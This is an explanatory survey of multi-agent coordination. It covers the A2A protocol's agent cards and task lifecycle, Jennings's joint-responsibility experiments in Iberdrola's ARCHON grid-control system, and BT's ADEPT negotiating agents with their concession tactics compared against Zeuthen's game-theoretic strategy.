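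An agent advertises itself by publishing an *Agent Card*, a structured file at a fixed web address. The card contains the names of the agent and its provider, the addresses at which the agent accepts messages, and the requirements for a client to prove its identity. It also lists the agent's skills, each with a description, example requests and the formats it accepts. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, notes that a client's software reads the skills when deciding whether to send work, so the examples are "closer to product copy than to documentation".

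The client then sends a message. The other agent, called the remote agent, may answer at once or open a *task* with its own identifier. A task starts as submitted and moves to working. It can pause as "input required" or "authorisation required" until the client supplies what is missing. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and then accepts no further messages. Ghumare counts a ninth state, which is only a technical placeholder. The client can ask for the current state, keep a connection open for updates, or have the agent notify it at a web address. Results come back as *artifacts*, such as a document or a set of data.

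Throughout, the client sees only what the remote agent returns. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this opaque execution, because the agents don't have to share their plans or how their tools work. A companion standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), covers how an agent connects to its own tools.

In A2A, the client picks one agent from its advertisement and sends it the work, which the agent may reject. The directed contract is the closest of Smith's mechanisms to this. A2A has no separate message types for announcements, bids or awards. In *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, Jones and Blount (2026) imagine a restaurant's agent that urgently needs ingredients and works with suppliers' agents that quote prices and delivery. This is a Contract Net in outline, but the restaurant's agent has to run the tender itself, deciding whom to ask, how long to wait and how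 to compare the answers. The main fields of the agent card describe what an agent can do but not how busy it is.

An A2A message labels its sender's role as "user" or "agent" and contains text, a file or structured data, but it has no performative. If a supplier's agent writes "we can deliver 20 kilos by noon for £90", the restaurant's language model must work out whether this is a firm offer or an estimate. Two companies could use an agreed data format to send binding bids inside A2A messages, but they would have to settle the format's meaning between themselves.

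The fixed task states partly provide what Singh wanted, because both sides can observe them. When a supplier's agent marks an order as completed, it makes a public claim. The protocol does not specify what must be true for that claim to be correct, so the outcome of a dispute over wilted lettuce would depend on the wording of the messages.

Beheshti, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing*, make a related complaint about today's agents in general. They find that agents advertise their abilities in unverified, non-binding natural-language descriptions. In their view, A2A and MCP still need proper contracts for what an agent can do and agreed terms for what delegating a task involves. They are promoting their own field, which spent two decades on such contracts for web services, but the gap they describe is real. Version 1.0 of A2A introduced signed Agent Cards,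 which help a client confirm who issued a card but don't show that the agent has the abilities listed on it.

### How far organisations use it

The most quoted figure comes from the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), which reports that supporters grew from more than 50 to more than 150 in a year. The Linux Foundation hosts the protocol and made the count itself, and an organisation can support a standard without running anything on it. The caption to Rijo's article counts firms using the protocol and gives a much lower figure, 5 of 22 AI firms.

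Named deployments are better evidence. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is adopting it to let people send messages and start calls through phone assistants. Google, Microsoft and Amazon support it on their cloud platforms. These examples show that A2A is in commercial use, although the Foundation is promoting its own project and gives no figures for how much work passes between agents of different companies.

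In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Rachel Neriya Schifter of Eon, a cloud data company, describes an assistant built from several specialist agents. Eon used A2A when three of them had to move out of the assistant's own process. Her team found that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking and passed on too little about where an answer came from for a second person to check it. She would choose A2A again, since the alternative was to write a separate interface for each of the three agents.

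## ARCHON: joint commitments in running an electricity grid

ARCHON was a European research project of the early 1990s that connected separate industrial programs so they could work on a problem together. One of its main applications was a control room in Bilbao, from which the utility Iberdrola ran the high-voltage network of northern Spain. Each program there already had its own job, so the programs did not bid for tasks as the nodes in a Contract Net do. The difficulty was keeping their work consistent while the network and their information about it kept changing. Nicholas Jennings, then a doctoral student in London, developed a theory of joint commitment from this problem and tested it on simulated versions of three of the programs.

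### The control room and its programs

*Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments* (Jennings, 1992) describes an electricity network covering 100,000 square kilometres, with 120 substations and 300 lines. The control room received the status of 20,000 switches, relays and breakers (devices that connect or disconnect a line) at least every ten seconds. After a large fault, three or more engineers shared the work. One diagnosed the cause from the alarms, another tracked which equipment had lost power, and another planned how to restore supply. They had to keep talking because automatic equipment was reconnecting lines while they worked, which could invalidate a diagnosis. A wrong or late decision could damage the network and put it out of action for hours.

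Iberdrola began building programs to support its engineers in 1988. By 1991 it had better data, but estimated that modifying its existing alarm-analysis program would cost more than writing a second one. It therefore kept the old programs and used ARCHON to put a layer of software around each. The layer started the program's tasks, exchanged messages with the other agents and recorded which results each of them needed. No central program controlled the agents. *Using Archon, Part 2* (Corera, Laresgoiti and Jennings, 1996) lists seven agents in the finished system, some existing programs and some custom-built.

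| Agent | Origin | Works from | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network monitor, diagnosis part | Existing link to the control system | Data from the network | Warnings of a disturbance; sorted alarms |
| Network monitor, restoration part | Existing link to the control system | Snapshots of the whole network | Corrected snapshots; power flows |
| Alarm analyser | Existing expert system | Alarms timed on arrival, accurate to about 5 seconds | Suspected faulty equipment |
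| Breaker supervisor | New expert system | Alarms timed at the event itself; snapshots | Suspected faulty equipment; malfunctioning breakers and relays |
| Blackout identifier | New | Alarms timed on arrival | The area that first lost power |
| Restoration planner | New | Snapshots; the diagnosis | Steps to restore supply |
| User interface | New | The other agents' results | Displays and simulations for the engineers |

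The alarm analyser and the breaker supervisor both looked for the faulty equipment, but used different evidence. The supervisor's alarms were more precise, but they had low priority on Iberdrola's communication lines, so in a large disturbance they could arrive late or not at all. The analyser therefore started first. Meanwhile, the blackout identifier worked out which area had lost power. The fault had to be inside that area, so the analyser could rule out equipment elsewhere. When the supervisor's list of possible faults arrived, the analyser used it to reorder its own. If neither agent sent anything, the analyser finished the diagnosis alone, more slowly and less reliably.

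The restoration planner had to wait for a diagnosis so that it would not send power through damaged equipment. If an agent later identified a different element as faulty, the planner made a new plan. An engineer could edit the plan, simulate its effects or request another.

### Why a shared plan is not enough

Jennings's first framework for such agents, GRATE, consisted of general rules for cooperation. For example, an agent that had produced information it believed useful to another agent would send it. GRATE worked until something unexpected happened. Agents then kept pursuing goals that one of them already knew were obsolete. Others dropped a requested task for something more urgent without telling whoever had asked for it, or waited for the results of a task that a partner had abandoned.

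A plan agreed beforehand does not prevent this, because it specifies only who does what when everything goes well. The agents also cannot promise to carry out the plan whatever happens. Jennings repeats a story by the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque about a robot sent to fetch its master a beer. In the kitchen it sees a chip pan on fire, but it brings the beer as instructed and leaves the house to burn, when it should have dropped the errand. In a team, however, when one member drops its part for a good reason, its partners may carry on because they lack the information that made it stop.

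Levesque, Cohen and José Nunes addressed this in *On Acting Together* (1990). Let p be the team's goal and q its reason for pursuing that goal. In a diagnosis, p might be "the team has identified the faulty equipment" and q "the network has a fault". The team has a *joint persistent goal* to achieve p, relative to q, if:

1. the members mutually believe that p is not yet true;
2. they mutually believe that they all want p to become true;
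3. until they mutually believe that p is true, that p can never be true, or that q no longer holds, they continue to mutually believe that each of them has p as a *weak goal*.

An agent has p as a weak goal if it is still trying to achieve p, or if it has privately concluded that p is achieved, impossible or no longer wanted and is trying to make this mutually believed. So an agent that discovers there is no fault may stop diagnosing, but it must still tell the others.

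Mutual belief requires each member to believe the statement, believe that the others believe it, believe that the others believe that everyone believes it, and so on without end. If messages can get lost, no finite exchange can guarantee this, because whoever sends the last message cannot be sure that it arrived. Jennings's programs only sent the partners a message, which falls short of mutual belief.

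### Joint responsibility

A plan can fail while its goal still makes sense. Jennings's *joint responsibility* model therefore keeps the joint persistent goal and adds a separate commitment to the agreed plan. An agent may give up the plan for any of these reasons:

- The plan is *invalid*: following it would no longer produce the desired result.
- The plan is *unattainable*: somebody cannot carry out one of the steps.
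- The plan is *violated*: somebody has not carried out a step as agreed.
- A partner is no longer committed to the plan.

An agent that gives up either the goal or the plan must stop its own related work and inform its partners. The joint work ends if the goal is abandoned, but if only the plan has failed, the team looks for a new plan or timetable.

In *Commitments and Conventions*, Jennings (1993) extended the idea to coordination in general. He defined a commitment as a pledge to undertake a course of action, and a convention as a means of monitoring commitments as circumstances change. He argued that all coordination between agents rests on commitments and conventions, and supported this by restating in these terms several techniques that mention neither. In a Contract Net with Sandholm and Lesser's penalties, for instance, the award creates the commitment and the penalty clause is part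 of the convention. Under joint responsibility, the convention instead lets an agent leave without paying a penalty, but only if it has a recognised reason and tells its partners.

### One fault, with and without the convention

Jennings implemented the model in a program called GRATE\*, which sets up joint work in two rounds of messages. If the alarm analyser needs help with a diagnosis, it becomes the organiser and asks suitable agents whether they will take part. It picks the smallest team that can do the work from those that agree. It then settles a time for each step, in order, with the agent responsible. In Jennings's example, the blackout identifier starts at time 19, the analyser's rough diagnosis at 20, the network monitor's watch for further changes at 21, and the final diagnosis at 36.

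An agent resolves clashes with its existing plans by priority. In another of his examples, the blackout identifier receives a task with priority 7 for times 20 to 35. It had planned to check some assumptions about restoration, a task with priority 6, from 19 to 29. It moves the check to 36–46, which pushes an update of its network model, with priority 3, from 38–44 to 47–53. If the new task had had a lower priority than the check, the identifier would have proposed a later time for it to the organiser.

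If the layout of the network changes during a diagnosis, the analyser's model of the network becomes incorrect and the plan is invalid, but only the network monitor can detect this. In Jennings's simulation, the monitor checks in rounds of 7 time units, a message takes 1 unit to arrive, and the whole diagnosis takes 68. If the layout changed 30 units into the diagnosis, the monitor would detect it at 35, when its fifth round ends. With the convention, the monitor then stops and informs the others. The analyser stops at 36, having wasted 6 units. The blackout identifier finished its part at 15, so it wastes no time. The team can then update its model and plan a new diagnosis.

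Without the convention, the monitor still stops at 35, but the analyser carries on to 68 and wastes 38 units. The analyser may also give the restoration planner a wrong answer to work from.

### The experiments

Jennings compared three groups, each made up of the alarm analyser, the blackout identifier and the network monitor. He used simulations because the real programs were too large, and the agents worked only on diagnosis. He later published the research in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), but the details here come from his thesis.

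The *responsible* group followed the model. Agents in the *selfish* group planned their work together in the same way, but an agent that detected a problem stopped without telling anyone. The *implicit* group had no joint plan. Its agents reacted to events as their designer had arranged, and sent each other data that the recipient was known to need.

Jennings introduced five kinds of trouble. Wasted effort was counted as the number of processing cycles between the event that spoiled the joint work and the moment an agent stopped its part. Work done before the event did not count, because it had been reasonable at the time.

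| Trouble | Responsible group | Implicit group | Selfish group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal no longer wanted: the fault was brief or never existed | Monitor informs the others | Same result: monitor sends the news as data | Others work to the end |
| Goal unattainable: too much data is missing | Analyser informs the others | Others carry on | Others carry on |
| Plan invalid: the network's layout changes | Monitor informs the others | Same result: monitor sends the news as data | Others work to the end |
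| Plan unattainable: the monitor's data feed breaks | Monitor informs the others | Others work to the end | Others work to the end |
| Plan violated: an agent postpones its step for an urgent task | Others reschedule | Others wait idle | Not compared |

The implicit group performed as well as the responsible one whenever the problem appeared in data that another agent was known to need, such as a change in the network. It performed worse when the problem concerned an agent's own progress, because its agents did not report this to each other. When the analyser stopped for lack of data, the monitor, which could not stop until it received a diagnosis, would have waited forever if Jennings had not added a time limit of 80 units.

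Jennings then varied the chance of trouble from 0 to 100 per cent, with each kind of trouble equally likely and its timing random. He averaged the results over 100 runs. Wasted effort rose in every group as trouble became more likely. The responsible group wasted the least and the selfish group the most.

The comparison with the selfish group isolates the effect of the convention, because the two groups differ in nothing else. But it is an easy comparison for the model to win, because agents that have already exchanged many messages to plan a task save very little by withholding one more. The implicit group is a harder test, and a designer could easily improve it by adding a rule that makes the analyser report when it gives up. Jennings argues that designers who use the model do not have to think of every such rule, because the model covers whole classes of failure. His experience with GRATE,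 whose rules he had written from intuition, supports this argument.

The measure also slightly favours the responsible group. When the monitor's data feed breaks, Jennings counts the other agents' further work as wasted, but he acknowledges that the team might sensibly finish the diagnosis without a monitor, in the hope that nothing important changes.

### What the coordination costs

Most of the overhead came from planning together. When a message took one cycle to arrive, the responsible group started its diagnosis at time 19, whereas the first agent in the implicit group started at 7. When a message took fifteen cycles, the responsible group started at 131 and the implicit group still started at 7. Each extra cycle of message delay therefore delayed the responsible group's start by eight cycles. This fits the protocol, which requires eight messages in sequence: the fault report, an invitation,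 a reply, then a proposed time and an answer for each of the two partners, and finally the announcement of the plan. With the slowest messages, the group spent over 120 cycles arranging a diagnosis that normally took 68.

Monitoring the commitments took little computation. Jennings limited how many coordination rules an agent could apply in each cycle, and expected this to make the responsible group perform much worse than the implicit one. He found little difference until the limit fell below five rules per cycle.

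He concluded that the overhead might be too high where joint work rarely runs into trouble. He also noted that the slow start came from the GRATE\* protocol, which assembled every team from scratch. A designer who knows the agents well can arrange much of the teamwork in advance and still require them to report when they drop a commitment. For a control room, where the same few programs face the same kinds of fault, that combination looks better than any of the three he tested.

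The agents in the implicit group relied on fixed roles alone. They started quickly because the designer had already decided which agents would react to what, but they coped only with changes the designer had provided for.

A central planner could handle the problem of uninformed partners by following everything and calling off work that had become pointless. Jennings rejected this because keeping the planner informed would swamp the communication links, the planner would become a bottleneck, and its failure would bring down the whole system. The last reason is strong in an emergency. The first two depend on scale, and are less convincing for three programs in one control room than for a large community of agents. None of the groups in his experiments had a central controller, so the experiments don't settle the matter. The organiser in GRATE\* is itself a limited central planner, although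 it has to negotiate times with its partners, and any agent can take the role for a given task.

### In service at Iberdrola

The seven agents went into operation in the Bilbao control room at the beginning of 1994, running on five computers. Jennings, Mamdani and colleagues (1996) report in *Using Archon to develop real-world DAI applications. 1* that the electricity system and a second ARCHON application, for controlling a particle accelerator, had both run online in the organisations they were built for. In their own assessment, the builders of the electricity system said it gave better diagnoses because it combined several kinds of evidence, and that it gave partial answers when one agent failed.

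The agents in service coordinated much as Jennings's implicit group did, by sending results to other agents listed as having a use for them. Their years of operation are therefore evidence that a company can connect old programs and gain from sharing their results. The evidence for joint responsibility comes from the simulations. The builders concluded that fairly simple forms of cooperation had brought significant improvements, and they next planned to change the agents' knowledge. Each of the main agents had to hold information about the entire network, which took a lot of memory. The alarm analyser also applied almost the same rules to relays at every voltage, although relays on the 400-kilovolt lines were more reliable than those on the 132-kilovolt lines. The builders wanted to replace the main agents with smaller ones that each covered part of the network.

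## ADEPT: British Telecom departments represented by negotiating agents

ADEPT (Advanced Decision Environment for Process Tasks) was a British research project of the 1990s in which software agents represented a company's departments and negotiated with one another over the work each would do. British Telecom (BT) and the engineering arm of the chemical company ICI worked on it with two universities. In *Agent-Based Business Process Management*, Nicholas Jennings, Faratin and colleagues explain that they based the agents' internal design broadly on ARCHON and GRATE.

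The programs in Iberdrola's control room served the same few engineers, and there was no reason for them to withhold results from each other. BT's departments also belonged to a single company, but each controlled its own staff and had other work to do, so an ADEPT agent could not order another to perform a service. The agent that needed the service (the client) had to agree terms with one that could supply it (the provider).

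### From a customer's enquiry to a quote

The researchers tried out ADEPT on the process BT used to quote a price for building a network at a customer's premises. *Implementing a Business Process Management System Using ADEPT* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2000) describes a simplified version of the process. The real one had 38 tasks and nine points where it could branch.

A customer contacts the sales department. BT records the customer's details and asks an outside firm to vet the customer. During the vetting, BT finds out what the customer wants. A customer who fails the vetting gets no quote. If a standard product meets the need, BT can quote at once from earlier examples.

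A bespoke network takes longer. While BT analyses the requirements in more detail, its lawyers check whether the service would be legal. At the time, for example, it was illegal to send unauthorised encrypted messages across France. An illegal request ends the process, and a doubtful one suspends it until the customer supplies more information. The designers then need a plan of the equipment already on the site. If the plan is missing or out of date, a surveyor may have to visit. After that, they design and cost the network, and the customer receives the quote.

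Companies usually managed such processes with workflow software, which follows a central description of all the activities and the routes between them. In *Autonomous Agents for Business Process Management*, Jennings, Norman and colleagues (2000) thought this worked well for simple processes but not for large ones, where people fall ill, jobs overrun and nobody can list every deviation in advance. They preferred to make each department responsible for its own part and to settle at run time who would do what, when and with which resources. They accepted that managers would have a more fragmented view of the process and find it harder to enforce a limit on its total time or budget.

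### Why there were nine agents

The designers gave an agent to each unit that controlled its own resources.

| Agent | Services it provides | Client |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Handling the enquiry from start to finish | The customer |
| Customer handling, London | Producing a quote | Sales |
| Customer handling, Edinburgh | Producing a quote | Sales |
| Legal | Advice on whether the network would be legal | Customer handling |
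| Network design | Analysing requirements; designing and costing the network; final costing | Customer handling |
| Survey team | Surveying the customer's site | Network design |
| Three outside vetting firms, one agent each | Vetting the customer | Customer handling |

Customer handling has two agents because the London and Edinburgh offices did the same job with little coordination, and neither had authority over the other. The three vetting firms competed for BT's business, so each has its own agent.

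*A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, by Sierra, Faratin and Jennings, describes an earlier version of the table of services, in which the legal agent advised the design department. In the 2000 version it advises customer handling, because those offices dealt with the customer and would have to tell them if a request was illegal.

ADEPT's developers chose to give agents to departments rather than to individual lawyers, designers and surveyors. They did this partly for simplicity, and represented people as resources that a department's agent could assign to tasks. The survey department also had an existing scheduling system that accounted for the distance between jobs and the amount of overtime. A single agent for the department could use that system's information when negotiating, which the developers found more efficient than giving each person an agent.

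The survey team was part of the design department, and only the designers needed its services, so its agent was subordinate to theirs. Agents at the same level could turn down each other's requests if these did not suit them. Jennings and colleagues required a subordinate agent to negotiate cooperatively and did not allow it to reject a proposal outright, although it could keep making counter-proposals, such as a later date for the survey.

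### What an agreement fixes

The agents recorded their deals in *service level agreements*, whose structure came almost directly from the legal contracts that BT's staff were already using. Sierra and colleagues list the contents:

- the name of the service, a unique identifier for the agreement, and the client and provider;
- whether the agreement covers a single use of the service or many;
- the longest the provider may take, and the times at which the agreement starts and ends;
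- the number of times the client may use the service in that period;
- the price per use;
- the penalty the provider pays for each breach;
- the information the client must supply;
- how the provider will report interim and final results.

The agents can compromise on price, timing, volume and penalty. In one example, the London office would pay between £1 and £20 for each vetting, and one of the vetting firms wanted at least £3. There is usually no room for compromise on the information the client must supply or the form of the result, because a provider can't do the job without the customer details it needs, and the client can't use a result in the wrong form.

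A one-off agreement covers a single use of a service. A standing agreement, which the researchers called "on demand", lets the client use the service whenever it likes, up to a maximum number of times. Vetting and final costing had standing agreements because every quote requires them, and negotiating each use separately would take more time and computing resources. A fresh negotiation fits the terms to current circumstances, which is more useful for occasional services such as legal advice, surveys and bespoke designs. The 1996 account also included a third kind of agreement, for services that the client needs several times on dates it knows in advance.

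Each type of agreement required the provider to reserve staff differently. For a one-off design, the design agent could book one slot. For a standing agreement on 40 vettings between 8.30 and 18.00, the vetting firm had to set aside enough capacity for the whole period and draw on it as requests arrived.

If a designer became unavailable, the design agent first tried to reschedule the work without breaking any agreement. If that was impossible, it approached the client to renegotiate before the deadline passed, and might have to accept a penalty. The convention in Jennings's joint responsibility model similarly required an agent to warn its partners, but did not include a penalty.

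### Scoring an offer

The researchers needed a way for agents to bargain over several matters at once without revealing their limits. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, adapted a scoring method from the negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa. An offer x gives a value x_j to each issue j, such as the price or the volume. The agent scores the whole offer as

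V(x) = w₁V₁(x₁) + w₂V₂(x₂) + … + wₙVₙ(xₙ).

Each V_j runs from 0 for the worst value the agent would accept, its reservation value, to 1 for the best. The weights w_j show how important each issue is to the agent, and add up to 1. Suppose the London office gives price a weight of 0.5, and volume and penalty 0.25 each. An offer halfway between the worst and best values on every issue has a total score of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5. In the BT system, any value outside the agent's range scored −100, which was enough to make the whole offer unacceptable.

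When an agent receives an offer, it works out the counter-offer it would send next. If the offer scores at least as well as this counter-offer, the agent accepts; otherwise, it sends the counter-offer. Once its deadline has passed, the agent rejects any offer and the negotiation ends. An agent may accept an offer it refused earlier because it has lowered its demands in the meantime.

The rule depends entirely on how the agent chooses its next offer. Faratin and colleagues gave three families of formulas for making that choice, which they called *tactics*.

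### Conceding as time runs out

A time-dependent tactic moves an agent from its opening offer to its reservation value as its deadline approaches. The fraction of its range that it has given up by time t is

a(t) = k + (1 − k)(t/T)^(1/b),

where T is the deadline and k is the fraction it gives up in its very first offer. A client, who wants a low price, offers min + a(t)(max − min). A provider asks min + (1 − a(t))(max − min). At t = T the fraction is 1, so each side offers its limit.

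The number b sets the shape of the curve. When b = 1, the agent concedes at a steady rate. When b is below 1, it holds firm most of the time and concedes near the end. Faratin and colleagues call such tactics *Boulware*, a term negotiation theorists took from Lemuel Boulware, a General Electric executive known for making trade unions one firm offer. When b is above 1, the agent concedes most of its range early, a tactic they call *conceder*. They also give an exponential formula, which makes Boulware agents wait even longer before conceding.

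Suppose a client can pay between 100 and 200, a provider wants between 150 and 250, both have a deadline of 10 periods, and k = 0. Any price from 150 to 200 would suit both. If both concede linearly, the client offers 100 + 10t and the provider asks 250 − 10t, so they meet at 175 after 7.5 periods. If the client instead uses b = 0.5 and the provider still concedes linearly, the client offers 100 + t² and they meet at about 168 after about 8.2 periods. The client saves about 7 by waiting a little longer. The table shows other combinations.

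| Client | Provider | Period in which they meet | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 7.5 | 175 |
| Slow (b = 0.5) | Linear | 8.2 | 168 |
| Fast (b = 2) | Linear | 6.8 | 182 |
| Slow | Slow | 8.7 | 175 |
| Slow, with a deadline of 8 | Slow | 7.7 | 191 |

These figures treat time as continuous. If two linear agents instead take turns, one period apart, the price depends on whose turn falls in period 7. If it is the provider's, it asks 180, and the client accepts because it was about to offer 180 in period 8. If it is the client's, it offers 170 and the provider accepts. The price is therefore 5 above or below the continuous-time figure.

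When both sides concede slowly, they agree on the same price as when both concede linearly, but later, and the delay can lose them the deal. If the client unexpectedly has to leave at period 8, it is offering 164 while the provider is still asking 186, so they part without a deal even though some prices were acceptable to both. A client that knew its deadline was 8 would have conceded faster and agreed at about 191, as the last row shows. A shorter deadline makes the client pay more, and a very short one can prevent a deal. With a deadline of 5, the client would reach its limit of 200 while the provider was still asking 225.

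Sierra and colleagues proved that two time-driven agents always agree if their ranges overlap and they have the same deadline, because at the deadline both offer their limits, and the client's limit is above the provider's. In practice the agents keep their deadlines private, so neither can be sure the deadlines match.

### Conceding because of resources or the other side's behaviour

Other tactics respond to how many alternatives an agent has. One version replaces the time formula with

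a = k + (1 − k)e^(−r), where r = μN/m.

N is the number of agents the agent is negotiating with, m is the average number of messages exchanged with each, and μ reflects how long it considers reasonable to spend on one partner. With k = 0, μ = 1 and a single partner, the agent has given up 37 per cent of its range after one message and 82 per cent after five. With three partners and five messages each, it has given up only 55 per cent, because if it lost one partner it would still have the others. This tactic caused trouble in the experiments because it ignores the deadline.

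Imitative tactics copy the other side's concessions. An agent can match them in proportion, match them in absolute terms with a small random change, or match their average over several rounds. If the provider drops from 240 to 228 when the client's last offer was 110, proportional imitation raises the client's offer to 110 × 240/228, or about 116, and absolute imitation raises it to about 122. These tactics keep an agent from conceding to an opponent that makes no concessions. But two imitators may negotiate forever if neither has a deadline.

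Sierra and colleagues also examined a time-driven agent facing a proportional imitator. Proportional imitation keeps the product of the two latest offers constant. If a time-driven provider opens at 250 and an imitating client replies with 100, the product stays at 25,000, so the offers meet near its square root, about 158. The imitator does very well here. If the client had opened at 80, the product would be 20,000, and when the provider reached its limit of 150, the client would be offering only 133. There would be no deal. A time-driven provider can therefore predict after two offers whether the negotiation will succeed, by checking that the product exceeds the square of its limit. (The inequality printed in the paper points the other way, but this is the direction that follows from its definitions.)

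An agent can combine tactics by taking a weighted average. If a provider's time tactic gives 240, its imitative tactic gives 230, and the time tactic has three times the weight, the provider asks for 237.5. Faratin and colleagues define an agent's *strategy* as the way it changes these weights during a negotiation. The weights may depend on the agent's progress with other partners, which extends the model from two parties to many.

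### Two negotiations at BT

Jennings and colleagues work through an example in which the London office needs a network design quickly. Both agents have a deadline of 8 periods. London will pay 10 to 20, and the design department wants 18 to 30. They also negotiate over volume and penalty.

London is in a hurry and is dealing with a colleague, so it uses the time tactic on every issue, with b = 5, and opens with a price offer of 15, halfway along its range. The design department can be tougher because it is the only provider. It imitates London on price and volume, the issues that matter most to the design department, and first asks for 27.6. London then raises its offer to 18.78, a factor of about 1.25. The design department divides its own price by the same factor and asks for 22.03.

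The department accepts an offer in period 6. The final terms score 0.18 for the design department and 0.065 for London. Both scores are low because the two ranges barely overlap. The scores differ because of the opening offers, since the two sides conceded at almost the same rate after that.

The price in this example moves money from one part of BT to another, so a better bargain for the design department does not benefit BT as a whole. The company needs the right work to be done in time, and it needs to avoid deals failing because one side held out. Competitive tactics are easier to justify in negotiations with an outside firm.

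In another illustration, London and Edinburgh both need vetting from the three outside firms. London has not dealt with any of them before and approaches all three at once. It wants an estimate of each customer's credit limit, but one firm can only return a yes or no, so that firm drops out. Of the other two, the firm with the shorter deadline concedes faster. London notices and gives less weight to matching that firm's concessions, to get a better deal from it. London eventually accepts that firm's offer and rejects the other's.

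Edinburgh, meanwhile, has started with the firm it prefers from past dealings, the same one London is about to reject. Edinburgh and the firm both concede quickly because they trust each other. Once London has rejected it, the firm accepts Edinburgh's latest offer to avoid leaving its capacity idle. Edinburgh never asks the firm that could not supply London's credit estimates, although that firm could have given the yes-or-no answer Edinburgh needed.

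### Testing the tactics

A designer cannot tell from a theory with this many settings which tactic to choose, so Faratin and colleagues ran simulations with one client, one provider and one issue, the price. They tested nine groups of tactics: slow, linear and fast conceders; three resource-dependent tactics with different levels of patience; and three kinds of imitator. They matched each group against every group in 200 randomly generated environments. They used one set of environments with long deadlines and another with short ones, and made sure the price ranges always overlapped.

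They scored each deal by where the price fell in an agent's range, and gave zero for no deal. A second measure allowed for a tax on every message. They also compared each result with a benchmark in which both sides declare their true limits and split the overlap equally.

In the first runs, clients unexpectedly did better than providers whichever tactic they used. One cause was proportional imitation. When a client raised its low offer by ten per cent, an imitating provider cut its higher price by ten per cent and so gave up more money. The other cause was that the client always made the first offer. The provider made its own one clock tick later, by which time a fast conceder's formula had already moved its offer most of the way to its limit. The gap disappeared when the researchers removed the imitators and chose at random which side started. For the remaining tests, they restored the imitators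 and kept the random start.

| Tactic | Long deadlines | Short deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Slow conceder | Good prices but far fewer deals than the others; average result below the linear and imitative tactics | Falls behind the fast conceder |
| Linear | Among the best | Best |
| Fast conceder | Many deals at poor prices; among the worst | Keeps making deals and improves its ranking |
| Patient resource tactics | Among the best, because they concede almost linearly | Drop sharply |
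| Impatient resource tactic | Similar to a fast conceder | About the same result as before; now among the better tactics |
| Imitators | Close behind the linear tactics | Around third or fourth place |

Faratin and colleagues had predicted that slow conceders would do best when there was plenty of time. Slow conceders scored highly on the deals they made, but they made too few. They also sent the most messages, and when the researchers deducted a penalty for each message, slow conceders did worse than fast ones. The patient resource tactics failed under short deadlines because their formula did not account for the time left.

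A provider that opened near the top of its range got better prices than one that opened near the bottom, but needed more rounds. Agents that conceded slowly made more deals, at worse prices, when they opened modestly. The paper concludes that, whatever the deadline, an agent should concede linearly or, failing that, imitate the other agent.

That advice depends on the opponents. In the worked example, a client facing a linear provider paid 168 by conceding slowly and 175 by conceding linearly, so if every company adopted the linear tactic, each would have a reason to concede a little more slowly. The simulations measured average results against a fixed mixture of nine groups, and the researchers expected a population made up only of slow conceders to behave quite differently. The simulations also tested only pure tactics and only bargaining over price, whereas the BT agents mixed tactics,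 changed the mixture during negotiation and bargained over several issues.

On average, only the linear and patient resource tactics matched or beat the benchmark. Every price within the overlap divides the same amount of money between the two sides, so a tactic can get more than an equal split only if its opponents get less.

### Rosenschein and Zlotkin's alternative

Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin approached the problem through game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In *Rules of Encounter* (1994), they looked for negotiating rules that the designers of different agents could agree on beforehand. In each round of their *monotonic concession protocol*, both agents propose a deal at the same time. If either finds the other's proposal at least as good as its own, they agree. Otherwise, they propose again, and neither may offer the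 other a worse deal than before. If neither concedes in a round, the negotiation ends without a deal.

The protocol leaves open who should concede and by how much. For this, Rosenschein and Zlotkin used a strategy named after the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen, who analysed wage bargaining in 1930. Each agent calculates how willing both sides are to risk a breakdown. If U_i is agent i's gain from a deal, with a breakdown counting as zero, its willingness is

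risk_i = (U_i(own proposal) − U_i(other's proposal)) / U_i(own proposal).

This is the share of its hoped-for gain that an agent would lose by giving in completely. An agent with little to lose by giving in has little reason to risk a breakdown in negotiations, so the agent with the lower share concedes just enough to make the other's share the lower one.

Suppose the client in the earlier example is offering 160 and the provider is asking 195. The client would gain 40 from its own proposal and 5 from the provider's, so its risk is 35/40, or about 0.88. The provider would gain 45 from its own proposal and 10 from the client's, so its risk is 35/45, or about 0.78. The provider must concede because its risk is lower. Lowering its price to 189 is enough, because the client's risk is then about 0.73 and the provider's about 0.74, so the client moves next. With small steps, the two converge on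 175, the price that maximises the product of their gains. John Harsanyi showed in 1956 that Zeuthen's reasoning leads in general to the agreement that maximises this product.

This calculation requires the client to know that the provider's limit is 150 and the provider to know that the client's is 200. If the agents have to declare their limits, they have a reason to lie, since a provider that claimed a limit of 170 would raise the price to 185. Game theorists try to design rules under which agents gain nothing by lying, but Sierra and colleagues thought that competing companies would not disclose this kind of information at all. An agent using their tactics needs to know only its own range and deadline, and the offers it has received.

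This privacy can cause agents to miss deals. Two agents that concede slowly and have different deadlines can fail to reach a bargain that would have suited both, whereas agents following Zeuthen's method with full information will find it. Privacy also makes it harder to trade one issue against another. If the client cares mainly about volume and the provider mainly about price, both may gain from a swap. Raiffa's method can find the best swap when both sides reveal their scoring functions. An ADEPT agent can concede faster on the issues it cares less about, as the design department did on penalties, but the model doesn't include a search for such swaps.

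Jennings, Faratin and colleagues conclude in the later paper *Automated Negotiation* that no approach is best everywhere. In some auctions, for example, the rules make honest bidding the best policy, so the agent needs hardly any strategy. Where the rules give the agent more choice, success depends on how well it reasons. They also note that a computer generally cannot find the best possible strategy in a reasonable time, which is an argument for simple formulas like those in ADEPT.

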